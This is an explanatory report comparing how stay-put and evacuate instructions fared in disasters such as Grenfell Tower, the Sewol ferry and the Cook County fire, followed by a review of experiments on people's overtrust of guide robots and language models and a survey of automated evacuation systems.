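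A fourth stairwell would have saved people above the North Tower's impact zone only if it had been far enough from the other three to escape the same damage. The building code required the towers' stairs to be "as remote from each other as practicable", but it set a minimum of only 15 feet between exit doors. In 1984 the city raised the minimum to 30 feet, or more on large floors, but did not apply the rule to existing buildings. Stairwell A in the South Tower had the same thin walls as the others and stayed open because of its location. For a tower hit by an airliner, the distance between stairwells may therefore matter at least as much as their number or the strength of their walls.

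## Did following instructions save or cost lives in other disasters?

People have died because they followed advice to stay put, both in the South Tower and in other disasters. But people have also died after obeying an order to leave, or because smoke filled the stairs they needed, so ignoring the announcement and leaving is not always the safer choice.

### Grenfell Tower, London, 2017

Grenfell Tower was a publicly owned block of flats with 25 storeys and one staircase. As in the World Trade Center, the plan was for people to stay put during a fire elsewhere in the building. Just before 1 a.m. on 14 June 2017, an electrical fault set fire to a fridge-freezer in a flat on floor 4. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2019) called this a relatively modest and perfectly foreseeable kitchen fire.

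Firefighters quickly put out the fire in the kitchen, but it had already spread to the cladding, panels with a combustible plastic core that builders had fixed to the outside of the tower during a recent refurbishment. Flames began climbing the east side at 1:09 and reached the roof 18 minutes later. The heat broke windows and let the fire into other flats. Some fire doors had no working self-closing device, and firefighters broke down others or wedged them open with equipment, so smoke spread through the building. Seventy-one people died, including a baby stillborn after his mother escaped.

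Moore-Bick found that the fire commanders could and should have decided to evacuate between 1:30 and 1:50, and that this would probably have reduced the number of deaths. Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who gave expert evidence, concluded that stay-put advice had effectively failed by 1:26, as Inside Housing reported. At 2:35 the emergency control room decided to tell callers to leave. At 2:47 the officer then in command at the tower withdrew the stay-put advice for everyone.

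The inquiry listed everyone who had been in the tower and used security camera footage to time most departures. Its figures therefore include people who died, whom the surveys of World Trade Center survivors could not cover.

| Time | People still inside | Escaped later | Died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:54 a.m. | 297 | 227 | 70 | 24 percent |
| 1:31 a.m. | 187 | 117 | 70 | 37 percent |
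| 1:50 a.m. | 129 | 59 | 70 | 54 percent |

The table leaves out the stillborn baby. Over half of the people still inside at 1:50 died, so leaving early was clearly safer. But the table exaggerates the benefit of deciding to leave early, because people on lower floors had less far to go and some of those who stayed may have been unable to walk down. Anyone who set off before 1:50 and died on the way also counts as still inside.

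It is harder to say how many people an order at 1:30 would have saved. According to the inquiry, the stairs had less smoke before about 1:50, although Lane thought smoke had already filled them by 1:40. They were dangerous by 2:20 but never impassable, and 59 people got out after 1:50. However, firefighters had no way to alert everyone at once, and the inquiry recommended equipment for sending an evacuation signal to all or part of a tall block. Without it, residents would have had to be told by telephone and by knocking on doors, and some would not have received the order in time. Even so, an order at 1:30 would have given most of the 187 people inside a better chance than waiting did.

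The firefighters' union, the FBU, objected that the Grenfell Tower Inquiry had harshly criticised firefighters before those responsible for the building's failures had faced serious cross-examination. The inquiry blamed mainly the system, and it praised the crews' courage. The fire brigade had not trained its commanders to recognise when a building needed evacuating or to organise an evacuation. According to the inquiry, the brigade's database entry for the tower listed the wrong number of floors, and the box for a tactical plan was blank. Peter Apps, who reported on the hearings for Inside Housing, quoted a description of the stay-put policy as "an article of faith". The first commanders seemed unable to imagine that the whole building might fail to contain a fire, much as the New York fire chiefs had not imagined a second aircraft.

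### What the 999 operators said

Operators on 999, the British emergency number, advised callers to stay put while knowing little about conditions in the tower, as 911 operators had done in New York. Early on, they told residents that the fire was still on floor 4 when it had already reached the top of the building. They also told people, without good grounds, that firefighters would come for them.

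The London Fire Brigade had been warned about this mistake. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a 14-storey block in south London, killed six people. The brigade then reviewed its emergency calls and questioned whether operators should assume that crews would reach callers quickly. It changed its policy, but the Grenfell Tower inquiry found that the operators in 2017 did not know that this assumption was dangerous.

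Brigade policy also required operators to stay on the line with trapped callers until they were rescued or could get out. There were far more such calls than operators, so staff had to end some calls to answer others. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry thought this alone should have shown senior staff that the procedure had become impractical. Other fire services took some of the calls but had no shared information about the fire, and at important moments callers got different advice depending on who answered.

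After the control room changed its advice, some operators did not make clear that callers had to leave, so the new instruction was easier to mistake for a suggestion, like the South Tower's announcement that people might wish to start an orderly evacuation. The inquiry still concluded that control room staff had undoubtedly saved lives.

### The Sewol ferry, South Korea, 2014

The *Sewol* was a passenger and cargo ferry carrying 476 people, many of them high school students on a trip. On the morning of 16 April 2014 it began to lean to one side. A student called the emergency number at about 8:52, according to The Diplomat (2024), and the crew repeatedly told passengers to stay in their cabins. The ferry capsized and sank, killing 304 people.

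A crew member of the South Korean ferry told the Associated Press that the captain first had passengers put on life jackets and stay where they were, and did not order an evacuation until about 30 minutes later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Evacuation order came too late on sinking South Korea ferry, survivors say* reported that the crew member was not sure whether anyone had passed this order on to the passengers. Several survivors said they never heard it. The captain and other crew members left the ship while passengers were still waiting.

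The Fire Safety Engineering Group at the University of Greenwich, which also studied the World Trade Center evacuation, estimated that passengers had about 17 minutes or more before the ship's list made movement very difficult. People in the South Tower had almost the same time before the second aircraft hit. The group thought it unlikely that all 476 people could have reached the assembly points, from which they could have left the ship fairly easily, but an immediate order would have let many of them try. An order given after 30 minutes would have come too late for most people below deck, even if they had heard it.

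Fishing boats and other commercial vessels rescued over half of the Sewol's 172 survivors, according to Asia News Network's *2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea left scars that never healed*. Suh (2014), writing for the Korea Policy Institute, an advocacy group, says that before the coast guard arrived, these boats picked up people who happened to be on deck or got out soon after the ship capsized. Being outside mattered more than disobeying the announcement, since some people on deck may never have had to decide whether to follow it.

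South Korea's Maritime Safety Tribunal concluded in 2025 that a steering failure began the Sewol's capsize and that cargo then shifted, according to The Maritime Executive's *Safety Panel Rules That Sewol Sinking Started With a Steering Failure* (2025). The ship was too unstable to recover. Waiting in a cabin on such a ship offers none of the protection of waiting in a flat with sound walls and a closed door. The stay-put advice was therefore wrong almost from the start, whereas at Grenfell it became wrong when the fire spread.

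Courts eventually convicted the captain of murder for abandoning the passengers. Asia Economy reported that prosecutors also charged 11 people over the coast guard's response, including its failure to order an evacuation. However, the courts acquitted the coast guard's former commissioner.

### The Cook County Administration Building, Chicago, 2003

People died in a Chicago fire after an order to leave the building. The fire started at about 5 p.m. on Friday, 17 October 2003, in a storage room on floor 12 of a county office building with about 36 storeys. The office floors had no sprinklers. The building normally held about 2,000 people, but only around 250 were still there.

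The building's plan was a phased evacuation of eight floors: the fire floor, two above it and five below. The building engineer went up to investigate, and a blast of hot gases knocked him down when he opened the door of the burning office suite. According to *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* (Proulx and Reid, 2006), he radioed for an evacuation of floor 12, then of the eight floors in the plan, and almost immediately of the whole building. At 5:05 a guard began announcing that everyone should leave by the stairs and avoid the lifts. Staff repeated similar messages every 15 seconds for two hours.

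The building had two stairwells, and the doors locked behind anyone who entered them. Firefighters chose the southeast stairwell to reach the fire, opened the door on floor 12, and started spraying water at about 5:16. Heat and smoke poured into the stairs. Survivors said the firefighters told people coming down to go back up. On the way up, they found the doors locked until one man discovered that the door on floor 27 had not latched. He wedged it open and shouted to the others. Some people got out there, but 13 could not reach it in time, and six of them died. Firefighters did not find them until about 90 minutes after the first alarm.

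So many people were still on the stairs because getting out took a long time. Survey respondents took five minutes on average to set off, and those from the upper floors took about 15 minutes to walk to the ground. With that delay and pace, someone who heard the 5:05 message on floor 30 would have passed floor 12 at about 5:19, about three minutes after the firefighters began their attack. People who left earlier or from lower floors got through the same stairwell safely.

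Everyone who used the other stairwell or the lifts also survived. Of the 89 people surveyed, 51 percent tried to use a lift despite the announcement, often because they were going home for the weekend anyway. The lobby cameras recorded a smaller share leaving by lift, 59 of 223 people, but that count includes only people who left after 5:05. The average lift ride took 1.3 minutes, compared with 8.9 minutes on the stairs. The lifts worked only because the building had no automatic system to take them out of service in a fire, so this is weak evidence for ignoring the rule in other buildings.

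The state's independent review, James Lee Witt Associates' *Cook County Administration Building Fire Review*, called the order to evacuate the whole building inappropriate. The fire was still confined to one suite when the engineer gave the order, and the reviewers thought he had acted on the danger to himself. But they did not include the order among the four main causes of the deaths, which were the lack of sprinklers, the locked stairwell doors, the firefighters' failure to search the stairs, and their decision to open the door on floor 12. The reviewers thought correcting any one of these would have prevented the deaths.

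City officials put more blame on the order. *Officials Faulted in Ill. Fire Deaths*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the head of a city agency saying that the order sent people from the upper floors, who had been far from the fire, into stairwells. The fire department's spokeswoman said that since 11 September people had assumed they must leave a burning high-rise, though "many times people are safer staying where they are" (Los Angeles Times, 2003). The department had reason to favour this explanation, because its own crew had opened the door. The survey gives little support to it as an account of the workers' thinking. Only eight of 78 respondents mentioned concern for their safety as a reason for leaving, while 37 mentioned smelling or seeing signs of fire and 24 mentioned the announcement.

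The evacuation order was probably unnecessary for the upper floors, but a better order would also have saved everyone. The announcements did not change after the firefighters chose their stairwell, so they never told people to use the other one. The fire department did not take control of the loudspeakers or tell building staff which stairs to keep clear. The recording of 911 calls from people trapped in the southeast stairwell picked up the announcement still telling everyone to evacuate.

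One 911 dispatcher did give directions that fitted the caller's position, staying on the line for over eight minutes and guiding the caller from the northwest stairwell out of the building.

### Twin Parks, New York, 2022

A fire at Twin Parks North West, a 19-storey apartment building in the Bronx, killed 17 people, eight of them children, on 9 January 2022. A faulty space heater started it in a third-floor flat, according to Bronx Times' *One year after the deadly Twin Parks fire* (2023). The flames did not spread beyond that flat and the hallway next to it.

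The smoke spread much farther. The front door of the flat should have closed behind the people who fled, but it stayed open. The fire commissioner, Daniel Nigro, said the fire would probably have stayed contained if the door had closed, Newsday reported. A stairwell door on floor 15 also failed to close. Smoke rose through the stairwell and killed people on floors far from the flames, according to NBC New York.

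Twin Parks is weaker evidence against leaving than Chicago, because these accounts explain how the smoke moved but do not establish how many of the dead had left their flats or what anyone had told them to do. The fire does show why even a small fire can make a tall building's stairs more dangerous than its flats. It also shows that leaving can endanger other people, since a person who leaves a burning flat by a faulty door can expose everyone above to smoke.

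### Two roofs in São Paulo

People drew opposite lessons from two fires in Brazil about going up to a roof. In February 1972 a fire in the 31-storey Andraus Building spread to 28 floors within 25 minutes, according to NIST's history of earlier evacuations. The offices had only one enclosed stairwell, about a metre wide. After a door on floor 5 failed, smoke and heat made the lower part of the stairwell impassable, and people fled upwards. About 300 reached a helicopter landing area on the roof. Another 200 were trapped in the stairwell, where rescuers reached them with ladders from neighbouring buildings. Sixteen people died. Nearly 500 were able to wait safely, helped by the wind and ventilation in the stairwell, and the fire did not spread to the top four floors.

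Two years later a fire broke out on floor 12 of the Joelma Building, which had 25 storeys and one open staircase. Helicopters could not rescue the people trapped on the roof, and 179 people died. Most of the survivors escaped in the building's four lifts. Operators took the lifts directly to the floors where people needed them, and the power stayed on during the early part of the fire.

NIST does not report what instructions people received in either building, so the two fires cannot show whether obeying them saved lives. They do show that copying an escape route from an earlier disaster is risky. The Andraus roof was a safe place to wait because of the wind and a landing area. The New York police's roof rescues in 1993 were also a poor guide to what would work in 2001.

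### What separates the cases

| Disaster | Main direction | Was the place of waiting safe? | Was there a clear way out? | When did the direction change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Tower, 2001 | Stay or go back | Until the second aircraft hit | Stairs and lifts, for 16 minutes | Partly, less than a minute before impact |
| *Sewol*, 2014 | Stay in cabins | No | Yes, for about 17 minutes | After about 30 minutes, and perhaps nobody announced it |
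| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | Stay in flats | Until about 1:26 to 1:30 a.m. | Yes, until about 1:50 | 2:35 by telephone, 2:47 for the building |
| Cook County, 2003 | Leave by the stairs | Probably, on upper floors | One of two stairwells became deadly after 11 minutes | Never |

The deadliest advice, whether to stay or to leave, sent people to or kept them in places the danger was going to reach. Staying put requires a place that can withstand the fire, and leaving requires a usable route. People can't tell from the instruction alone whether either condition is met. A closed door may determine both, since it protects the people behind it and keeps smoke off the stairs. At Grenfell, in Chicago and at Twin Parks, doors that were open or that firefighters had forced let smoke into places where people were trying to survive.

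Time matters as much as the choice of instruction. At Grenfell, the stairs filled with smoke roughly 20 to 25 minutes after leaving became the better option. In the other three cases, people had between 11 and 17 minutes to act. A correction that takes an hour is effectively too late for the people who received the instruction. The order in Chicago would have done no harm if someone had updated it at 5:16, and the stay-put advice at Grenfell would have done much less harm if commanders had dropped it at 1:30.

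Scripted directions were not reliably better than improvised ones. Operators at Grenfell mostly kept to a script after it had stopped making sense. In Chicago, the engineer abandoned a script that would have kept most of the people who died out of the stairwell. The South Tower's announcer improvised the advice to stay, so improvised guidance has failed both when it told people to leave and when it told them to stay.

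### The fires nobody investigates

These disasters cannot show how often stay-put advice works, because they are a selected sample. Governments hold inquiries when many people die. When a kitchen fire burns out behind a closed door and the neighbours stay in bed, nobody writes a report on their decision to stay. Counting famous disasters therefore makes both kinds of instruction look worse than they are, probably stay-put advice most of all, because its successes are uneventful.

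Proulx and Reid explain that fire officials adopted the advice to stay put after numerous people died in the corridors and stairwells of high-rise buildings, far from where the fires had started. In most cases the victims would have been safe if they had stayed where they were. James Lee Witt Associates noted that, leaving aside terrorist attacks, fires had killed very few people in American high-rise offices since 1980. Sprinklers and sound construction contributed to this, as well as good instructions.

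The Local Government Association's 2011 guide to fire safety in purpose-built blocks of flats in England gives the most useful figure on ordinary fires. Of more than 8,000 fires in such blocks in 2009–10, only 22 required the fire service to help evacuate more than five people. This is good evidence that most fires stay small, but the figure does not count neighbours who left without the service's help, and it cannot show that anyone who stayed would have been hurt on the stairs. It also predates the refurbishment of Grenfell, and combustible cladding can make a building much less able to contain a fire than its age or original design would suggest.

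Even a very low failure rate does not settle whether residents should be told to stay put, because one failure killed 71 people at Grenfell. But evacuating every block for every fire would send many people down stairs each year, including frail people at night, and nobody has good figures for how many would be injured.

### Present policy in Britain and New York

Stay-put advice remains the usual plan for blocks of flats in England. Owners of many buildings with dangerous cladding have switched to evacuating everyone at once until they can replace it. Moore-Bick asked for plans and equipment for when stay-put advice fails, better communication between control rooms and commanders, and regular checks on fire doors. He did not recommend ending the advice in general.

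England has since adopted some of these ideas. Since December 2022, official building guidance has called for new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall to have evacuation alert systems, which let firefighters sound an alarm on chosen floors. Under a change published in 2024, new blocks of that height need a second staircase if the application is made on or after 30 September 2026. From 6 April 2026, the Fire Safety (Residential Evacuation Plans) (England) Regulations 2025 require the people responsible for tall blocks to try to identify residents who would struggle to get out on their own, offer them an individual assessment, and agree with them what they should do in a fire.

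New York's fire department bases its advice for apartment buildings on whether the building is fireproof. In a fireproof building, people should normally stay in their flat with the door closed unless the fire is there. In a building that is not fireproof, they should leave and close the door behind them. Offices have separate rules, and since 2001 the city has required tall office buildings to plan for emergencies other than fire, including evacuation of the whole building.

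The advice for fireproof apartment buildings depends on doors that close. A 2018 city law requires owners to keep apartment doors self-closing, according to Welcome2TheBronx's *Self-Closing Door Law Failed to Save Bronx Fire Victims* (2022), and housing inspectors issued 37,917 violations for broken fire doors in 2022. Shortly after the Twin Parks fire, THE CITY (2022) found more than 18,000 open violations for self-closing doors in 10,000 buildings. The housing department considered three-quarters of them immediately hazardous, but it had no record of repairs months after citing the owners.

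## Do people follow machines too readily in an evacuation?

In all of these disasters, the directions that failed came from people. A machine might do better because it could correct its advice to everyone at once, but only if people follow it when it is right and notice when it is wrong. Researchers call it overtrust when people rely on a machine whose performance does not justify it in that situation. Most of the evidence about overtrust in evacuations comes from one group of roboticists, who began at Georgia Tech and continued under Alan Wagner at Penn State.

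### Smoke in the hallway

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on whether people would follow a robot they had just seen make mistakes. Georgia Tech's announcement, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so the guidance was not really automated, though the volunteers had good reason to think it was.

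While each volunteer sat behind the closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer then opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had used to enter. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

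All 26 volunteers followed the robot, which is enough to show that most people like them would. If only 85 percent of such people were willing to, all 26 would follow it in about one experiment in 70. The evidence that the robot's mistakes made no difference is much weaker, because each group had only 13 people. If the mistakes had put off one person in ten, there would still have been about one chance in four that nobody refused.

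The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller trials of different failures. For several of them, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's count for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. A later account by the same group implies only two refusals, but the difference is too small to matter.

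In the most extreme trial, the robot pointed into a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. According to Gizmodo, two of the six people squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the exit. The paper's abstract stresses that most people did not leave by the safe way they had entered, but only two of those four went where the robot pointed. All six said afterwards that they would not trust it again. Six people are too few to estimate how common such behaviour would be.

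The main result is also weaker evidence of overtrust than it sounds. The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had used to enter the building, so the robot's direction towards a different exit was not obviously wrong. Gizmodo similarly suggested that people might have assumed the robot knew the fire was near the marked exit. The dark room result is clearer evidence of overtrust, but it comes from far fewer people.

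### A theory that failed in the smoke

The researchers had expected people to abandon a robot that had let them down. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, explain why. They treat trust as a decision about risk, which arises when a person could rely on a guide or choose an alternative that does not depend on the guide. For the decision to involve trust, the person must prefer the possible outcomes in this order:

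following a good guide > finding one's own way > following a bad guide

The risk of following is then:

risk = loss if the guide is bad × probability that the guide is bad

People follow a robot if this risk is lower than the risk they are willing to accept. Watching the robot drive in circles should raise the probability in the formula, so fewer people should follow it.

Online trials had come out as the theory predicted. Volunteers used the arrow keys to move through a simulated maze, with or without a robot's help. When the instructions said they would survive only if they found the exit in time, a single failure by the robot cut their willingness to follow it in the next maze by 50 percent. When the stake was a cash bonus of up to a dollar, their willingness fell by 30 percent. Some who no longer trusted the robot kept using it because they thought it was better than no guidance.

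Wagner and colleagues offer several explanations for the different result in the smoke. The most interesting is that many volunteers never made the choice that the theory describes. In the survey afterwards, many said they had looked almost entirely at the robot and had not noticed the exit sign, which would have left them with no other route to compare. If this is right, "overtrust" is partly the wrong word, and a brighter exit sign might have helped more than a warning about the robot. The researchers also suggest that stress makes people passive and willing to accept instructions, but the experiment did not test this.

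### When an apology works

If people do stop trusting a robot after a mistake, they may ignore it later when it is right. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner looked for ways to regain that trust. Online participants followed a simulated robot through an office to a meeting room. Then a fire alarm sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

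In the emergency, 71 percent of participants followed the robot if it had earlier taken a direct route to the meeting room, but only 24 percent did if it had taken a detour through another room. An apology or a promise to do better had no significant effect if the robot gave it straight after the detour. If the robot gave either one during the emergency, or the message "This exit is closer," almost as many people followed it as followed the robot that had taken the direct route. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the wording mattered and not just the extra attention.

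The researchers suspect that people find a promise about "this time" more convincing than one about "next time", which may never come. The experiment supports this better for promises than for apologies, because timing made a statistically significant difference only for promises. The researchers also left out the 29 percent of otherwise eligible participants who could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results apply to people who take in what a robot tells them. Many people in a real fire might not.

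Participants did not check the false claim that the exit was closer. A machine can therefore regain people's trust without becoming more reliable.

### A robot against a crowd

People in a burning building usually have other people around them. Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, put 480 online participants in a simulated office and varied three things: whether the robot had taken a roundabout route earlier, whether a crowd of animated people ran the other way, and how the robot gave directions. Either one robot led the participant all the way to an exit, or three robots stood at junctions and each pointed towards the next. The robots' exit and the crowd's exit were equally far away, and neither was visible from where participants started.

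| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75 percent | 27 percent |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60 percent | 19 percent |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45 percent | 2 percent |
| A mistake and a crowd going the other way | 12 percent | 3 percent |

The crowd influenced people more than the mistake did, and the two together led nearly everyone to ignore the robot. The robots that pointed did badly throughout, which is a practical problem because they are much easier to build than robots that lead people through a changing building.

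Sixty percent of participants followed the robot after it made a mistake when there was no crowd, compared with 24 percent in the trust-repair trial. The two simulations differed in several ways, but participants in the trust-repair trial could see a clear exit sign, and most of those who didn't follow the robot went to the marked exit. This fits the idea that people follow a doubtful guide mainly when they can't see an alternative.

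Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, then had the robot give explanations. They used the hardest case in the table above, in which the robot had made a mistake and the crowd ran the other way. In that case, 12 percent had followed the robot.

| The robot's message | Followed it |
|---|---|
| An invitation to follow, with no reason | 22 percent |
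| "because I am a robot" | 25 percent |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32 percent |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44 percent |

Only the last two were significantly better than silence. The comparison with silence is also imperfect, because the 12 percent figure came from the earlier experiment, not from people recruited at the same time. A longer message about the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building persuaded no more people than a short one, and it slowed them by about seven seconds. As in the trust-repair trial, the most persuasive reason was false, since the two exits were equally far away.

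Evidence from physical robots in crowds is scarce. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a trial by another team in which a real robot shortened a simulated evacuation but influenced only about 12 percent of the evacuees to follow it. By contrast, all 26 people followed when each was alone with a robot.

### Virtual reality

Wagner's group has moved much of its work into virtual reality because realistic emergencies are difficult to stage safely and online games may not feel urgent. In Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues' *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), participants wear a headset and special shoes that let them walk through virtual university buildings. A robot makes two obvious navigation errors, and then either a gunman or a fast-spreading fire appears. In both cases the robot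 leads people away from clearly marked exits.

The design addresses the objection that volunteers in the smoke experiment may have thought they had to follow the robot. Before the emergency, the robot tells participants that they can use any exit and asks them to lead the way out of the first building. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, added a comparison group whose robot announces an emergency and switches itself off. They also planned to use a suit that delivers electrical stimulation to make virtual injuries hurt. They report that people take the simulated shooting seriously and behave much as in earlier physical experiments, but they do not say how many followed the robot.

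It is uncertain whether the headset is worth the trouble. In *Comparative analysis of fire evacuation decision-making in immersive vs. non-immersive virtual reality*, Zhang, Paes and colleagues (2025) had people choose among three exits while varying the smoke, the distance, and what other people did. They found no significant overall difference between decisions in the immersive and non-immersive versions. This is reassuring about the cheaper online trials, but the study did not compare either version with a real fire.

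Physical trials have continued on a small scale. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) filmed 14 people following real robots and used the footage to predict how evacuees move. Such predictions might help a robot judge whether someone is still following it, but they don't show whether that person should follow it.

Outside evacuation, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in unclear images, with advice from a robot. When the robot disagreed at random, participants tended to reverse their own judgements. A physically present robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and the most human-looking robot was only modestly more persuasive than the least human-looking. By contrast, participants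 in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But these are self-reports, and Wagner found that participants' recorded movements often contradicted their own accounts of what they had done.

### Too much trust, too little, or both

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it against other evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust a computer less than its record deserves, often after seeing it make a mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) briefly review earlier research and conclude that people trust computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

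In the evacuation trials, the volunteers who went into the dark room seem to have trusted the robot too much. But the 76 percent of online participants who refused to follow a robot after one detour may have trusted it too little, since a poor route to a meeting room is weak evidence about whether it can find a fire exit. Deciding whether people follow machines too readily requires knowing how often the machine is right, and the participants had only one journey to judge by.

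Jones and colleagues studied how feedback affects people's reliance on a language model, a program that converses in ordinary text. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a model instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the model that was always right 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the model that was always right persuaded them 38 percent of the time, and the one that was always wrong 48 percent.

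People relied heavily on the model from the start, rather than beginning cautiously and building up trust, and they relied on it less only after seeing evidence of its errors. With feedback, participants relied on the model more than on human advisers (83 percent against 65 percent). Conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer did.

These were reasoning questions and nobody was in danger, so the figures do not apply directly to a fire. The point about feedback probably does, because someone who follows a bad direction down a stairwell may learn that it was wrong only on reaching the smoke. A language model could also respond to the objections of a hesitant evacuee, which the robots with fixed messages could not do. That would help if its directions were right but cause harm if they were wrong.

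### The alarms people ignore

People's readiness to follow a robot is hard to reconcile with how they respond to fire alarms. Wagner notes that many people do nothing when an alarm sounds because they assume it is false. According to Georgia Tech, people also sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know.

In the telephone survey by Averill and colleagues, under 5 percent of the North Tower's survivors and under 1 percent of the South Tower's said a fire alarm made them leave. Much of this was because the alarms came late or were not a signal to leave, rather than because people ignored them. The North Tower's alarm did not sound until 12 minutes after the impact, when most survivors had already set off. In the South Tower, the siren that Brian Clark remembered came just before a message that there was no need to evacuate.

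An alarm and a guide robot also address different decisions. An alarm warns people in an apparently normal office that something may be wrong, and most of them have heard false alarms before. The robot in the smoke experiment showed people which way to go after they had seen smoke and wanted to get out. So someone might ignore an alarm and follow a faulty robot five minutes later without any change in their general attitude to machines. Wagner hopes robots will also help with the earlier decision by approaching people who linger at their desks, but the smoke experiment did not test this.

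### Did the volunteers believe it?

The most common objection to the smoke experiment is that the volunteers may not have believed in the fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists doubts the researchers raised themselves. Participants may have known they were not in real danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the study required it. Students may also trust technology more than other people do.

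Some volunteers dismissed the risk as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. This is only partly convincing, because people who thought it was staged had good reason to do what the experimenters seemed to want, and people who thought it was real may have followed for other reasons. Wagner also warns that news of a fake emergency in a university building spreads quickly among students, so researchers have to finish within a few days.

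The strongest reply comes from a field study that Wagner and colleagues describe, in which another team had a robot wait outside a locked student dormitory and ask passers-by to let it in. The people it approached did not know they were in an experiment, so they could not have been trying to please an experimenter. Groups let it in about 70 percent of the time, and individuals did so about 80 percent of the time when it looked like a food delivery machine. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in anyway. However, many of the people approached were students, and holding a door open is a much smaller decision than choosing an exit.

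The online trials recruited hundreds of adults across the United States, so the objections about students and sample size do not apply to them. But their participants stopped following a robot after a mistake, so the larger samples do not confirm the most alarming result. Wagner says that physical experiments meant to check the simulations have had mixed results, and argues that researchers need both simulations and physical experiments.

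Neither the smoke experiment nor the online trials included a person giving the same directions as the robot. A stranger in a fire marshal's vest might also have sent all 26 volunteers to the back exit. The smoke experiment shows that people alone in a smoky hallway will accept directions, but not that they accept them more readily from a machine than from a person.

### Why the loudspeaker had less hold

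Many people in the South Tower ignored an official announcement, while the volunteers followed a robot that had just driven in circles. The later experiments help to explain how their situations differed.

| | Smoke experiment | South Tower, before the second impact |
|---|---|---|
| What the direction asked | Leave by another exit | Stay, or go back to the office |
| What people could see | Smoke and a robot | From some windows, the burning North Tower |
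| Other people | None | Colleagues, managers and wardens |
| Experience of the guide | One short journey | For some, the 1993 bombing |
| Whose behaviour is known | Everyone's | Mostly the survivors' |

The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because of the survivorship bias in the South Tower accounts.

Another difference is that the robot offered people a way out, which they already wanted, while the announcement asked people who were already leaving to turn round. To test the same kind of deference, an experiment would need a robot that told people who had seen the smoke to go back into the conference room and wait.

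People in the South Tower also had more ways to check what they heard. In Nayyar and Wagner's trial, only 12 percent of people followed the robot when it had made an earlier mistake and a crowd was running the other way, which suggests how much such cues can matter. Someone in the South Tower who remembered 1993 and saw colleagues heading for the stairs was in a similar position, but the crowd in the simulation was made up of animated strangers, and not all survivors of 1993 distrusted the announcements.

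But a crowd is not always a reliable check. Hundreds of people waited in the sky lobby on floor 78, and seeing one another wait may have made it seem reasonable to stay. In Nayyar and Wagner's simulation, the crowd's exit was no better than the robot's.

The Port Authority employees who waited on floor 64 of the North Tower were in a position closer to that of the volunteers. They were in a group, but had little independent information to check the telephone advice against.

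## What automated evacuation guidance exists, and could it have helped on 11 September?

The people on floor 64 got contradictory advice because each telephone desk had different information. One central system would have given them a single answer, though not necessarily the right one. Several such systems now exist, but few are strictly automated guidance. In most of them, a person still decides which way to send people, while the machine works out the options or delivers the message.

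| System | Who or what chooses the direction | Status in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded voice alarm | The alarm panel, following settings fixed in advance | In ordinary use |
| Earthquake warning to phones | A computer, from ground sensors | In use on the US west coast |
| Exit signs that change direction | Building software or its operator | On sale |
| Route calculation from sensors | A computer ranks the plans and a person picks one | Tested in a railway station |
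| Wildfire zones and phone alerts | Fire commanders | In use |
| AI in emergency call centres | Software, mostly for routine calls | In use in some centres |
| Guide robots | A computer or a hidden researcher | Experiments only |

### Recorded voices and earthquake warnings

The simplest of these systems is a recorded voice. When a smoke detector or wall alarm is triggered, the building's alarm panel plays a stored message over the loudspeakers. In a large building, the panel can automate phased evacuation by playing one message on the fire floor and another elsewhere. Because the message is recorded, an announcer can't add an instruction to return to the office. But the message is written in advance, so its writer has to guess what the emergency will be.

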